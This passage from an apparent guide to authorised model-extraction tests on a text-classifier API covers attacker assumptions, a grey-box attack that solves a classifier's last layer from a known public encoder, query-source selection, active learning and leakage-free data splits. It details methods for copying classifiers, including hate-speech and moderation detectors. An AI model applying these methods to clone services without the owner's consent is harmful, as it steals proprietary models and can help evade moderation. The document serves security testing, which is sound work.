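Oliynyk and colleagues add a fourth assumption, the use of pretrained models, which they say earlier work had overlooked. All four apply to a text classifier:

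| Assumption | Weakest attacker | Strongest attacker | Invented test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to relevant texts | No real texts, only generated strings | Texts from the same source as the target's training data | Public customer messages about other companies |
| Detail of the outputs | Class only | Probabilities for every class, or an explanation of each answer | Probabilities for all three classes |
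| Knowledge of the architecture | None | Exact architecture | None |
| Pretrained models | None | The public model from which the owner started | A general public language model |

The paper argues that all its recommendations transfer to other domains, but doesn't test this on text. The argument is convincing for the four assumptions, since anyone attacking a classifier needs inputs, receives outputs and has to start from some model. The paper is more cautious about its open questions, which came from work on images and may matter less in other domains.

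The easiest assumption to get wrong is which texts the attacker can obtain. Researchers often split one public dataset in half, train the target on the first half and give the attacker the second. Some papers call the second half merely related data, but Oliynyk and colleagues count it as original data because it comes from the same distribution as the target's training texts. An outsider would rarely have texts that similar. Oliynyk and colleagues also find that attacks using related data from a different source are the least studied, although this may be the most practical case. The invented test uses such data because few people can obtain the company's own messages, while anyone can collect public complaints about parcels and phone contracts.

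The test normally assumes the same output detail that the API returns to an ordinary customer. If some customers pay for probabilities and others receive only a class, the specification should state which level the test assumes. How output detail and architecture affect agreement is considered at the training stage.

A team inside the company may know the target's architecture even though the assumed attacker doesn't. If so, it should choose a different architecture for the substitute, as Oliynyk and colleagues recommend when the attacker doesn't know the target's. One safeguard is to give the choice to a colleague who has read only the public documentation.

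Of the 47 papers on image classifiers, 29 don't state whether the copy started from a pretrained model. This omission would be worse for text, because an attacker can download a language model that has already learned English. The specification should name the exact pretrained model used for the copy and, if possible, record whether the target started from the same one.

### When the attacker knows the encoder

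Knowing one extra fact about the target can make a large difference to an attack. Many text classifiers combine an encoder, which turns the text into a list of numbers, with a small classification layer, which turns those numbers into a score for each class. The encoder is often a public model such as BERT, while the classification layer is private. In *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021) considered an attacker who knows which public encoder the owner used. They call this "grey-box" access because it lies between white-box and black-box.

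If the owner left the encoder unchanged, the attacker can run it at home and compute the same numbers as the target does for any text. Only the classification layer is then unknown. Write *e*(*x*) for the encoder's numbers for the text *x*, *a* for a class's weights, *b* for its constant and *p* for its probability. For class *i* compared with class 1,

$$\log p_i(x)-\log p_1(x)=(a_i-a_1)\cdot e(x)+(b_i-b_1)$$

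The attacker gets the left side from the API and computes *e*(*x*) locally, so each reply gives one linear equation for every class after the first. BERT-base, the standard version of BERT, produces 768 numbers per text, so each of these classes has 768 unknown differences in weights and one unknown difference in constants. Replies to 769 suitable texts are enough to solve for them. Tramèr and colleagues had solved a logistic regression model in the same way, but here the encoder does the harder part of the processing, which is turning the text into useful numbers.

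The attack used 769 queries to copy a two-class sentiment classifier built on an unchanged BERT-base, and the copy agreed with the original 100 percent of the time. If the invented classifier had the same design, sending 769 short messages would take 77 seconds at the rate limit and cost 77 cents.

With the unchanged encoder, however, the target classified only 75 percent of the test sentences correctly, compared with 91 percent when its owner had also trained the encoder on the task (fine-tuning). The attacker's encoder no longer produced the same numbers as the fine-tuned one, and agreement fell to 83 percent with 1,821 queries. On a harder task, judging which of three ways two sentences relate, the attack reached only 44 percent agreement with 3,456 queries, compared with about 33 percent for random guessing.

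Ordinary training on the target's answers did better against fine-tuned models. With 6,734 queries drawn from Wikipedia, it reached 93.3 percent agreement on the sentiment task. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues also tried a hybrid method, training a copy and then solving for its last layer using the same answers. They report that with this larger number of queries, the hybrid improved agreement in 15 of 18 combinations of model and task, by at most about 4 points. On the BERT-base sentiment classifier, it did slightly worse, at 92.5 percent.

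The team should therefore ask the owner whether the encoder is public and whether they fine-tuned it, since a list of architectures would not show either. An owner who gets good accuracy from an unchanged public encoder saves on training, but should expect a grey-box test to produce a near-perfect copy for very little money. The attack also needs the API to return probabilities. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues expect rounding or altering these to help as a defence, but did not test this.

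### Production or a staging copy

A team with the owner's help can often test either the production service, which customers use, or a staging copy, which is a separate installation where the owner tries out changes.

A production service includes everything a real attacker would face, such as rate limits, defences, and any processing before or after the model. Oliynyk and colleagues strongly recommend testing attacks on real services for this reason, but they also want the set-up to stay fixed during the evaluation. A live service often can't meet both conditions, because the owner may update the model at any time.

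Testing a deployed classifier can also affect its customers. The 2025 red-teaming guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that testing in production can slow the service down and interfere with its anomaly detection. If the system learns from its inputs, the guide advises agreeing beforehand on how far the owner could restore it. The guide is about systems built on large language models, but the same risks apply to a text classifier that receives thousands of extra calls.

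The owner can freeze the model on a staging copy, and the team can repeat a failed run there without disturbing anyone. Japan AISI cautions that staging results may differ from production results. Traffic monitoring is the clearest case, because a monitor that finds unusual requests by comparing them with those of thousands of customers has nothing to compare on a staging server where the test is the only traffic.

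It is usually best to run the main measurement on a frozen staging version and then send a few hundred of the same held-out texts to production. If staging and production give the same class every time, the agreement figure probably holds for production too. If they differ on some of these texts, the copy's agreement with production can be higher or lower than its agreement with staging by at most that share. For example, if the copy agrees with staging on 92 percent of the texts, and staging and production differ on 3 percent, the copy must agree with production on between 89 and 95 percent. In the invented test, that range includes the 90 percent threshold, so the team would have to measure the copy against production directly.

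Testing the defences themselves requires the production system, or a staging copy with realistic traffic. The Alan Turing Institute notes that a defence is difficult to validate without exposing the model to actual extraction attempts. Japan AISI suggests that testers consider having some protections lifted temporarily. That may be sensible for keeping a service stable, but extraction results obtained this way apply to a different target, and the report has to make this clear.

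### A pilot of 200 calls

Documentation is often out of date, and owners forget things, so a pilot of 200 calls is used to check the specification against the real API. In the invented example, the pilot costs about 20 cents, or somewhat more if some messages are long. The calls count towards the authorised cap.

A useful split is 180 everyday messages, chosen at random from the texts the team plans to use, and 20 edge cases. The edge cases should include an empty message, messages just below and just above the length limit, a message in an unsupported language, and a few exact repeats. To find out whether the service cuts long texts without warning, the team can write a message that is neutral up to the length limit, with a bitter complaint after it, and send it with and without the complaint. If the probabilities are identical, the service probably cut the complaint before classifying the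 message.

The everyday messages give a first estimate of the class shares. If complaints make up 10 percent of traffic, the classifier should label about 18 of the 180 messages as complaints, though the count will usually vary by chance between 10 and 26. A count of only two would suggest that the team's texts don't resemble the company's traffic, or that the owner defines a complaint more narrowly than the team assumed. The pilot is too small to detect finer differences, such as whether the true share is 8 or 12 percent.

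The bill depends on text length, so the team counts the characters in each message, calculates the billing units and compares the total with the provider's usage record. A mismatch is easy to investigate after only 200 calls. It may mean that the provider counts bytes, in which case an accented letter can cost more than a plain one.

The team should list every type of error it finds, including replies that report success but contain no class. A pilot with no errors is only weak evidence that errors are rare. An error that affects 1 in 100 everyday messages has about a one in six chance of not appearing in a sample of 180, and it would spoil about 100 calls in a run of 10,000.

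The team can use response times to estimate how long the main run will take. If each reply takes half a second and the script waits for it before sending the next message, the script makes two calls a second. Ten thousand messages would take about 83 minutes at that rate, compared with 17 minutes at the hypothetical limit of 10 calls a second. The team can then decide whether saving that time is worth sending several calls in parallel within the limit.

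The pilot may also end early. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a monitoring defence that can cut off a suspicious client after as few as 100 queries. If this happens in an authorised test, the team should log the number of calls and contact the owner, because the cut-off is itself a test result. Completing all 200 calls doesn't show that the API is unmonitored, since a monitor may need a longer window to detect copying.

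After the pilot, the team corrects the factual entries in the specification, such as length limits and error types, and dates the final version. It does not change the thresholds in the success criterion, because the pilot does not train a copy or measure agreement. The team keeps the pilot messages out of the held-out set because it has already seen the target's answers to them.

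## Choosing the texts to send

The specification defines which texts the assumed attacker can obtain. The team now has to collect a pool of these texts and choose which ones to send, since the query budget rarely covers the whole pool. Both choices affect how good the copy will be for a given number of calls, and it is hard to make up for a badly chosen pool by selecting carefully from it.

### Where the texts can come from

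| Source | What the attacker needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The service's own traffic | Real messages from the service's users | Few outsiders have any, and they contain personal data |
| Public text from the same domain | A public collection of similar messages | Tone and class shares may differ from the traffic |
| Unrelated public text | An internet connection | Most answers may fall into one class |
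| Random words | A word list | The target's answers may be close to arbitrary |
| Text from a language model | A language model and a description of the task | Messages may be repetitive and too tidy |

*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* lists an attacker's own legitimate queries among the possible inputs, so the source in the first row is available to outsiders as well as insiders. In the invented example, a shop that already pays the company to sort its inbox has thousands of real messages along with the target's answers. It could train a copy on them without making any extra calls. If the owner worries about such a customer, a test with public complaints about other companies will probably understate the risk.

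### How much the domain matters

He, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, copied four classifiers built on BERT. Two judged the sentiment of reviews and two sorted texts by topic. The team queried each target with Amazon reviews and, separately, with articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, using one query for every text in the target's training set. They also tried the target's own training texts, without the human labels. The figures are accuracies in percent:

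| Target | Target itself | Copy from target's own texts | Copy from reviews | Copy from news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot reviews | 85.5 | 86.5 | 85.3 | 84.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 95.6 | 95.7 | 94.1 | 91.1 |
| AG News topics | 94.5 | 94.5 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| Blog topics | 97.1 | 96.8 | 88.2 | 83.1 |

On AG News, news text produced a better copy than reviews did, though five times as many reviews produced a slightly better one, at 91.3 percent. The blog classifier also sorts texts by topic, but for it reviews worked better than news by 5 points. Bloggers presumably write more like reviewers than like reporters, so a team should look for texts that match the target's traffic in style as well as subject. For the invented classifier, angry posts to a phone company are a better choice than newspaper articles about phone companies.

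The source of the texts had a larger effect on agreement for a different target. In *MeaeQ*, Dai, Lv and colleagues (2023) copied a classifier of IMDB film reviews using 320 randomly chosen texts. Agreement was 84.7 percent when the texts came from the target's own training reviews, 76.5 percent when they were sentences from another set of film reviews, and 63.2 percent when they were sentences from Wikipedia. The target returned only hard labels, and each figure is an average over ten runs.

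### Random words and Wikipedia

In the best-known work with unnatural text, from 2019, Krishna and colleagues copied classifiers without using any realistic examples of the task. They made each random query the same length as a real Wikipedia sentence, using words picked at random from the 10,000 most common in the corpus. Their Wikipedia queries were also somewhat unnatural, because they replaced every rarer word with a random common one, producing sentences such as "The hamlet was established in Light".

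On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences with two classes, 67,349 random-word queries produced a copy that agreed with the target on 92.8 percent of the test sentences. Wikipedia queries raised this to 94.9 percent. On MNLI, where the classifier decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, agreement was 80.4 percent with random-word queries and 82.2 percent with Wikipedia queries, using 392,702 queries.

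The source can matter more than this two-point gap implies, because the conditions favoured random words. The number of queries equalled the size of the target's training set. With a tenth as many queries on SST-2, the copy's accuracy was 75.9 percent from random words, compared with 89.6 percent from Wikipedia. The copies also benefited from BERT's pretraining. A small question-answering model trained without that pretraining scored 79.5 out of 100 after learning from the target's answers to real questions, but 55.9 after learning from its answers to random-word questions.

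Other teams had less success with random words. *ActiveThief* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) used substitute models that learned word representations from scratch. On AG News, 100,000 random strings gave 35.5 percent agreement, while 89,000 Wikipedia sentences gave 90.1 percent. Dai and colleagues started from BERT, but with far smaller query budgets than Krishna and colleagues, and also found that random words did not work well.

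SST-2 also has no class for texts that express no opinion, so the target had to label the hamlet sentence positive or negative. It returned positive with a probability of 99.99 percent. A classifier with an "other" class can put almost any irrelevant text there.

### When most answers fall into one class

The invented classifier would almost certainly label the hamlet sentence "other", since it is neither a question nor a complaint. Suppose it did the same for 99 in 100 Wikipedia sentences and split the rest evenly between "question" and "complaint". The team would then get 50 questions and 50 complaints from 10,000 calls. The other 9,900 answers would mostly train the copy to recognise encyclopedia prose.

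Dai and colleagues report a similar imbalance, as high as 30 to 1, from sending random sentences to a hate speech detector. At that ratio, 191 queries yield about six examples of the rarer class. Their copies trained on 191 random Wikipedia sentences agreed with the target on 45.2 percent of the test texts and were 50.0 percent accurate. Neither figure varied measurably over ten runs. Most likely, every copy had learned to give the same class to every text.

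Sentence pairs can have the same problem. When Krishna and colleagues paired unrelated Wikipedia sentences for MNLI, the target almost always returned "neutral" or "contradiction", and the copy reached only 52.0 percent accuracy. When they made the second sentence by shuffling the words of the first, the target generally classified it as following from the first, and accuracy was 56.1 percent. Replacing three words of the first sentence instead gave a more balanced mix of labels and raised accuracy to 76.0 percent. The first sentences came from the same corpus each time, so the improvement came from how the team built the pairs.

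The team can catch this by counting the classes as the answers arrive, starting with the pilot. Public sources can also be skewed the other way. A consumer complaints forum, for example, has many complaints but few of the thank-you notes and address changes that the invented target classifier labels "other". The team could mix forum posts with product questions and routine messages from elsewhere, and record the proportions. An attacker could do the same, since they could also find the imbalance by counting the API's answers.

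Besides the imbalance, the target's answers to unfamiliar text may depend on its random seed, in which case the copy can't learn much from them about ordinary messages. Krishna and colleagues found that five versions of a target that differed only in their random seed often disagreed on scrambled questions. They then sorted the scrambled questions by how well the five versions agreed and trained copies on different portions. The questions with the most agreement produced much better copies than an equal number chosen at random. An attacker has only one version of the target and can't sort texts this way, but the result helps to explain why realistic texts work better.

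### Text from a language model

A language model can write messages that resemble the target's traffic, and the team can request more messages in whichever class is rare. The target still has to label each message, even one written as a complaint. If it labels that complaint as a question, the result is especially useful because it shows where the target separates the two classes.

The closest published evidence on such queries comes from image classifiers. *StolenLoRA* (2025) used a language model to write prompts for synthetic images, and the attack performed much worse without the language model. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) reports that, with fewer than 20,000 queries, its attack using artificial images outperformed every earlier attack that used unrelated real images. Text may be easier because the language model writes the query directly, but this is a guess.

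Generated messages tend to resemble each other. If the team asks a language model for 3,000 complaints about late parcels, it will probably get many that differ only in the name of the courier, and removing these near-duplicates leaves a smaller set than planned. Real customers misspell words, paste in old emails and change the subject halfway through. The team can ask for all this in its prompts, but it should compare a sample of the results with real messages before relying on them. It also has to check whether the language model's provider allows customers to train classifiers on its outputs.

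Text classifiers remained easy to copy in 2025. That year, *HateBench* copied three hate speech detectors, Perspective, Moderation and Tweet-Hate, and the copies agreed with the originals 93.3 to 95.5 percent of the time. On hate speech data generated by language models, one copy of Perspective was slightly more accurate than Perspective itself (84.1 against 82.1 percent). The comparisons of query sources by Krishna, He and Dai and their colleagues are older, and stronger pretrained models may have since narrowed the gaps they found between sources.

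### Selecting texts under a fixed budget

Suppose the team has collected 50,000 public messages and may send 10,000 of them. The simplest method is random sampling, in which the team shuffles the messages and sends the first 10,000. The sample will have roughly the same mix of classes as the full set, and the team doesn't need a model to choose it.

#### Active learning

Active learning uses the partly trained substitute to decide which texts to send next. With the settings that Pal and colleagues used, a budget of 10,000 would work as follows:

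1. Set aside 2,000 calls, 20 percent of the budget, for a validation set.
2. Send 1,000 random texts and train a first substitute on the answers.
3. Run the substitute on every text left in the pool, which requires no calls to the target.
4. Use a selection rule to choose 700 of these texts, and send them to the target.
5. Retrain the substitute from scratch on all the training answers collected so far.
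6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until ten rounds have used the remaining 7,000 calls.

One selection rule picks the texts on which the substitute is least certain. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly over the classes:

$$H(x)=-\sum_j p_j(x)\,\log p_j(x)$$

Here *pⱼ* is the substitute's probability for class *j*. If the substitute gives a message 0.97 for "other", 0.02 for "question" and 0.01 for "complaint", the entropy is about 0.15. If it gives another message 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the entropy is 1.08, close to the three-class maximum of 1.10. The rule would send the second message before the first.

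This rule can select 700 messages for which the substitute gives similar uncertain predictions. The K-center rule is designed to select a more varied set. It picks the message whose predicted probabilities are furthest from those of any message already chosen, adds it to the chosen set, and repeats. The distance depends only on the probabilities, so the rule may treat two very differently worded messages as near-duplicates.

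Pal and colleagues tested both rules on Wikipedia sentences, with targets that returned only hard labels. They report these agreement figures, in percent:

| Target | Queries | Random | Uncertainty | K-center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (film-review sentences) | 10,000 | 76.5 | 77.2 | 77.1 |
| MR | 30,000 | 82.4 | 83.5 | 84.0 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 10,000 | 71.7 | 73.5 | 77.7 |
| IMDB | 30,000 | 79.2 | 82.2 | 82.9 |
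| AG News | 10,000 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| AG News | 30,000 | 84.2 | 87.0 | 86.0 |

Active learning beats random sampling in every row of the table, but mostly by only a few points. The paper gives one figure for each setting and no measure of spread, and the spread seems to have been large. On IMDB, the copy trained on randomly chosen texts agreed with the original classifier 78.8 percent of the time at 15,000 queries, 74.7 at 20,000 and 80.7 at 25,000. Extra data shouldn't make a copy 4 points worse, so that drop is probably chance, and all but one of the gains in the table are smaller than that drop. The 2019 version of the work has a more impressive result on a classifier with six question types, where K-center reached 71.8 percent with 30,000 queries and random sampling reached 60.4, but the test set had only about 500 questions.

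#### Filtering and clustering

MeaeQ, Dai and colleagues' method, chooses all its texts before the first call. It starts with a large public corpus, in their case Wikipedia, and a language model trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another. For each sentence in the corpus, the model estimates the probability that a short description of the task, such as "This is a movie review," follows from it. The method keeps only sentences with a probability of at least 0.95.

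The second stage removes redundancy. The method turns each remaining sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses k-means clustering to sort the vectors into one group for each call in the budget. It then sends the sentence closest to the centre of each group. With a budget of 200 calls, it sends 200 fairly different sentences.

Dai and colleagues compared MeaeQ with random sampling and with the uncertainty rule, at very small budgets. They ran random sampling in two ways, choosing all the texts at once or in rounds as in active learning. The table gives average agreement over ten runs, in percent:

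| Target | Queries | Random, at once | Random, in rounds | Uncertainty | MeaeQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 191 | 45.2 | 44.3 | 53.2 | 75.8 |
| Hate speech | 574 | 47.7 | 51.0 | 78.7 | 81.0 |
| SST-2 | 201 | 67.8 | 73.9 | 74.1 | 82.5 |
| SST-2 | 536 | 78.6 | 84.0 | 82.8 | 86.5 |
| IMDB | 120 | 53.4 | 55.2 | 56.3 | 65.3 |
| IMDB | 320 | 63.2 | 59.8 | 72.6 | 79.9 |
| AG News | 360 | 75.9 | 81.1 | 76.3 | 81.9 |
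| AG News | 960 | 82.3 | 80.0 | 84.0 | 85.3 |

The gain is largest on hate speech, where random Wikipedia sentences produced useless copies at 191 queries. It is smallest on AG News, and Dai and colleagues suggest this is because many Wikipedia articles already resemble news. They also copied a detector they had made by instructing ChatGPT to label hate speech. With about 1,531 queries, the best copy from their method agreed with the detector on 85.4 percent of texts, compared with 76.6 percent for the uncertainty rule and 59.8 percent for random sampling. Each figure is the best of ten runs, so a typical run would do worse.

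The method may help the invented team much less, because the team already has messages from the right domain. With 120 queries to the IMDB classifier, MeaeQ's selection from Wikipedia reached 65.3 percent, while random sentences from the other set of film reviews reached 70.8. With 320 queries, MeaeQ reached 79.9 percent and those sentences reached 76.5, but random picks from the target's own training reviews reached 84.7. Filtering is a good substitute when the attacker lacks a relevant source. Clustering also matters less as the number of queries grows, and once that number equals the number of filtered texts, clustering selects all of them.

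The description in the filter also needs to be chosen carefully, because it can favor one class. "This is a movie review" selects texts by topic, whatever their sentiment, while "This is a hate speech" selects for a single class. A team that filtered its pool for "This is a complaint" would risk having too few examples of the other two classes.

### Always run a random baseline

A selective method needs a random baseline to show whether the selection helped or the pool was simply good. The baseline should use the same pool, number of calls, starting model and training procedure. The table from Dai and colleagues shows why the procedure matters. On SST-2, random picks made in rounds gave 5 to 6 points more agreement than random picks made at once. Both are ordinary random samples, so the difference must come from the training procedure or from chance. Uncertainty sampling beat random picks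 made at once in all 12 settings, but lost to random picks made in rounds in three of them.

The choice of query pool can also make attacks hard to compare. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, four of the six attacks take their queries from one shared pool and the other two construct their own. If one of those two does better, the reason may be its queries or its training method.

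Newer results on images don't clearly favor one method. *Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025) found similar trends in agreement for random sampling, an entropy rule and a K-center rule, while *StolenLoRA* used its query budget more efficiently by choosing inputs on which the substitute was less confident. For the invented test, random sampling from public customer messages is a sensible main method, with K-center as a second run if the budget allows.

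If the authorisation permits enough calls, the team can send the whole pool once and then replay each method offline, revealing only the answers for the texts that the method selects. Both methods are then tested on the same target, and the team can repeat the comparison with several random seeds without further calls. When calculating an attack's query cost, the team should count only the texts that the method selected, including its validation texts.

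### Personal data and harmful content

Public text can still be personal. He et al. used Trustpilot reviews and posts from a blog corpus, which people wrote for their own purposes. Someone complaining to a pharmacy may mention an illness. Before sending anything, the team should search the pool for identifying details and drop messages about health or other sensitive matters unless the test needs them.

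Replacing names and numbers with invented ones in the same format is usually better than deleting them or using a marker such as "[NAME]". Deleting a name can leave a sentence that no customer would write, and a marker may affect the target's answer. The team can check whether invented names affect the answer by writing a few messages of its own and sending each with several names. It should not send an original customer message alongside the cleaned version, since this would disclose the removed details.

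A test of a hate speech or abuse classifier needs some harmful texts, because a pool without them produces the one-class problem again. MeaeQ's filter selected Wikipedia sentences about Nazi ideology and racial violence for this reason. Many of those sentences describe hatred without expressing it, so a team can include some difficult material without collecting abuse from social media. A language model may refuse to write the worst examples or may tone them down, so the copy would not be tested on them.

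The team should tell the owner before sending such texts, so that the moderation staff don't treat them as a real user's posts. Anyone who labels the texts for the control model should also know what they will be reading and be free to decline. Some material, such as child sexual abuse content, is illegal even to possess, and the team must not collect it for any test. If the classifier covers such material, the team should leave that class out and record the omission in the specification.

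## Splitting the data into query, validation and held-out sets

Before the main run, the team divides its texts into three sets and keeps them apart, so that the copy can't earn agreement by repeating memorised answers. The invented test uses 13,000 texts:

| Set | Texts | Source | Labels needed | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 10,000 | Public customer messages | Target's answers | Training the copy |
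| Validation | 1,000 | Public customer messages | Target's answers | Choosing settings and deciding when training stops |
| Held-out | 2,000 | The company's everyday traffic | Target's answers, plus human labels if the team reports accuracy | Final measurement |

The validation texts come from the same public source as the query texts because the assumed attacker has no other texts. If the team tuned the copy on the company's real messages, it would be testing a better-informed attacker than the one specified. The attacker also has to pay for the target's answers to the validation texts.

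Annotators who supply human labels shouldn't see the target's answers, which could influence their own. The held-out set must also exclude any texts used to train the control model, or the comparison between copy and control will be unfair.

### The order of work

1. Fix the held-out set. The owner draws 2,000 messages at random from recent traffic, strips identifying details and hands them over.
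2. Give every text a group, based on its author, thread, template or date.
3. Assign whole groups to the sets, so that no group has members in two of them.
4. Search for exact and near duplicates across the sets. Delete any query or validation text that matches a held-out text, and any query text that matches a validation text.
5. Save a dated list of the texts in each set, then start the main run.

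The held-out set comes first so that step 4 deletes messages only from the public pool, which has 50,000 and can lose some. Deleting from the held-out set would change what it measures, and the change can be large. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of datasets that represent malicious programs as pictures, reports that removing duplicates raised the largest class in one dataset from 12.9 to 29.4 percent of the test set and left some small classes in another with no test images.

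Some projects delete from the test set anyway. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a collection of phishing websites, drops any test page that is too similar to a training page. This makes sense when the training data are scarce or already fixed. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend leaving a dataset's predefined test set unmodified so that results can be compared with earlier attacks. Deleting from the query set follows that recommendation.

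Very short messages such as "Where is my parcel?" will turn up in any large sample of customer messages, so a real attacker would have them too. Deleting them therefore makes the test slightly too hard. If they make up much of the traffic, the team can train one more copy with them left in and report both results.

### Grouping related texts

Messages from one customer tend to share phrases, signatures and complaints. If the team trains the copy on one of these messages and tests it on another, some of the copy's agreement with the original classifier comes from those shared features. In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (2019), Arango, Pérez and Poblete found that two users had written 65 percent of the hateful messages in a widely used collection of tweets. Reported F1 scores for leading detectors exceeded 90 percent on this collection (F1 combines the share of hateful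 messages a detector finds with the share of the messages it flags that are hateful). On users who did not appear in the training data, the score fell below 44 percent. A few prolific posters on a complaints forum could distort an extraction test in the same way.

Messages from the same thread belong in the same set because replies quote earlier messages. Messages based on a shared template are harder to notice, since a consumer organisation may publish a model complaint letter that people both post on forums and send to the company. A single event, such as a network outage, can also produce hundreds of similar complaints in an afternoon. The team can treat each such day as one group or take the held-out messages from later weeks than the query texts.

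*A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) describes a quick way to find templates. It makes a fingerprint from each email's subject and first hundred characters, puts all emails with the same fingerprint in the same set, and then checks that no fingerprint appears in two sets. Customer messages need further checks, because unrelated complaints can share a fingerprint if they start with the same long polite opening, and copies of one letter can get different fingerprints if their first lines contain different names.

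Public datasets often omit the author of each text. Arango and colleagues asked the organisers of another tweet dataset which messages shared an author, and the organisers declined, partly for privacy reasons. An owner can avoid this problem by replacing each customer's name with an arbitrary code. If nobody can supply the grouping, the team should say so. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of time-series datasets, marks each split as leaking, clean or unknown, and an extraction report could use the same three labels.

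### Finding near duplicates

Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *CyberCane*, a study of phishing detection, describe a procedure that works for most short texts:

1. Normalise each text by ignoring differences in case and spacing and shortening web addresses to the name of the site. Texts that are now identical are exact duplicates.
2. Cut each text into overlapping runs of three to five characters, and give rare runs more weight than common ones.
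3. Compute the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 when two texts have the same mix of runs and 0 when they share none. Pairs at 0.90 or above are near duplicates.
4. Merge matching pairs into groups. If A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one group.

The team then split whole groups into training, validation and test sets. When the test emails came from a different collection, the team lowered the threshold to 0.80 and removed any test group with a member that similar to a training email. The invented test also has two separate sources, so 0.80 is a reasonable starting point. The team running it should read a few dozen pairs on either side of the threshold and move it if the pairs look wrongly sorted.

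Replacing every number with a marker also helps to identify repeated customer messages. Jaccard similarity, a simpler measure, divides the number of words two texts share by the number of different words across both. "My parcel 4471 is late again" and "My parcel 9032 is late again" share five words out of seven, which gives 0.71. *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (Soltaniani and Ghafari, 2026) uses thresholds of 0.8 when each word counts once and 0.7 when repetitions count too to find repeated code snippets. The parcel messages fall below the 0.8 threshold, but they become identical once a marker replaces the numbers.

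Merging pairs can group texts that have little in common, because a long chain of small differences can connect them. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of photographs of computer hardware, avoids this by choosing one image as the centre of each group and admitting only images that closely match it, a rule that also works for text.

Comparing 2,000 held-out messages with a pool of 50,000 means checking 100 million pairs, which an ordinary computer can handle. For much larger pools, *PhreshPhish* uses locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts similar items into the same bucket so that most pairs don't need to be compared.

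Matching runs of characters does not reliably catch paraphrases. If the team used a language model to reword messages, the team should record which original each version came from and group each original with its reworded versions.

Duplicates are common enough to justify this work. In the benchmark that Soltaniani and Ghafari examined, only 22 percent of 97,479 snippets were unique. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that 35.2 percent of the test documents in a well-known collection of scanned pages have a duplicate or near duplicate in the training set. The rate was 82 percent for specifications and 7 percent for emails, so an overall figure can hide a badly affected class. The validation set overlapped with the training set at almost the same rate as the test set did, so another random split would not have helped.

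### How leakage inflates agreement

Leakage means that information about the held-out texts has reached the copy during training. A target that always gives the same text the same answer makes exact duplicates especially flattering, because a copy that has memorised its training answers will match every one of them. *E-Waste-Bench* measures the problem with a leakage rate, which in an extraction test is

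$$L=\frac{\text{held-out texts with a group mate in the query set}}{\text{all held-out texts}}$$

For the hardware photographs, the rate was 0.75 with a random split and 0 when whole groups stayed together. The agreement a team measures is then a mixture:

$$A_{\text{measured}}=L\,A_{\text{leaked}}+(1-L)\,A_{\text{clean}}$$

Suppose 30 percent of the held-out set leaked, and the copy agreed with the target on 98 percent of the leaked messages and 87 percent of the others. The measured agreement would be 0.3 × 98 + 0.7 × 87 = 90.3 percent. The copy would pass the 90 percent threshold even though it agreed with the target on only 87 percent of the messages that were not in its training data in any form.

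Hakim and colleagues found a much worse case of leakage in their own earlier work. Their emails came in families of four, with one original and three rewrites by language models. A random split left 96 percent of the test emails with a relative in the training set. Their detector found 99.7 percent of the phishing among those emails and 82.1 percent among the rest. Only 89 emails had no relative in training, so the lower figure is uncertain by at least 8 points either way, but the gap is 17.6 points. The detector worked by looking up similar known emails, so leakage could help it more than most classifiers.

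The type of model affects how far scores fall when duplicates are removed. Soltaniani and Ghafari used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses. When they tested only on unique snippets, a random forest fell from 0.89 to 0.65, while a fully fine-tuned GraphCodeBERT, a language model for code, fell from 0.97 to 0.90. They changed both the training and test data, so leakage may not explain the whole drop. A copy built on a large pretrained model may suffer less inflation than an older type of classifier, but 7 points of inflation would still decide the result of the invented test.

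The malware audit suggests a check that needs no retraining. The team takes one trained copy and compares how often it agrees with the deployed classifier on held-out texts that have a near duplicate in the query set and on those that don't. Higher agreement on the near duplicates may mean that overlap is inflating the overall result, though templated messages may also be easier to classify than others. *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (2023) measures how many words each test text shares with the most similar training text. The team can use the same measure to check whether agreement rises steadily with overlap.

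A split can be unsound even if removing duplicates leaves the score unchanged. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), an audit of brain scans, the best model scored 0.950 both before and after duplicates were removed from the test set, but other scans from the same patients were still on both sides of the split. Customer messages would have the same problem if duplicates were removed but different messages from the same author remained on both sides.

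### Why the held-out set should match the traffic

The owner wants to know how well a copy would handle the messages the service receives, and results on a convenient public dataset may differ. *HateDay* (2024) tested hate speech detectors on randomly drawn tweets and found that academic test sets had largely overestimated their performance. Earlier comparisons had also ranked academic detectors above Perspective, a commercial API, but Perspective often did better on the random sample. The ranking of two copies of a text classifier could likewise depend on the test data.

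A random sample should include every customer group the service handles and cover complete weeks, since Monday's messages may differ from Saturday's. The owner shouldn't remove messages because they are short, misspelled or hard to classify. The report still has to include any held-out text that the target doesn't answer.

#### A second held-out set from the query source

A separate sample of public messages helps to explain a disappointing result. In the invented test, this would add an optional 500 texts to the 13,000. Suppose the copy agreed with the target on 94 percent of these texts and 88 percent of the everyday traffic. The copy would have learned to handle public messages well, but those messages would differ too much from the company's own. Texts from a better source would then probably help more than additional texts from the same forums. If agreement were 88 percent on both, the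 likelier causes would be too few queries or a weak substitute model. The validation set gives a rough estimate of agreement on public messages at no extra cost, but the estimate is slightly too high because the team has used that set to choose the copy.

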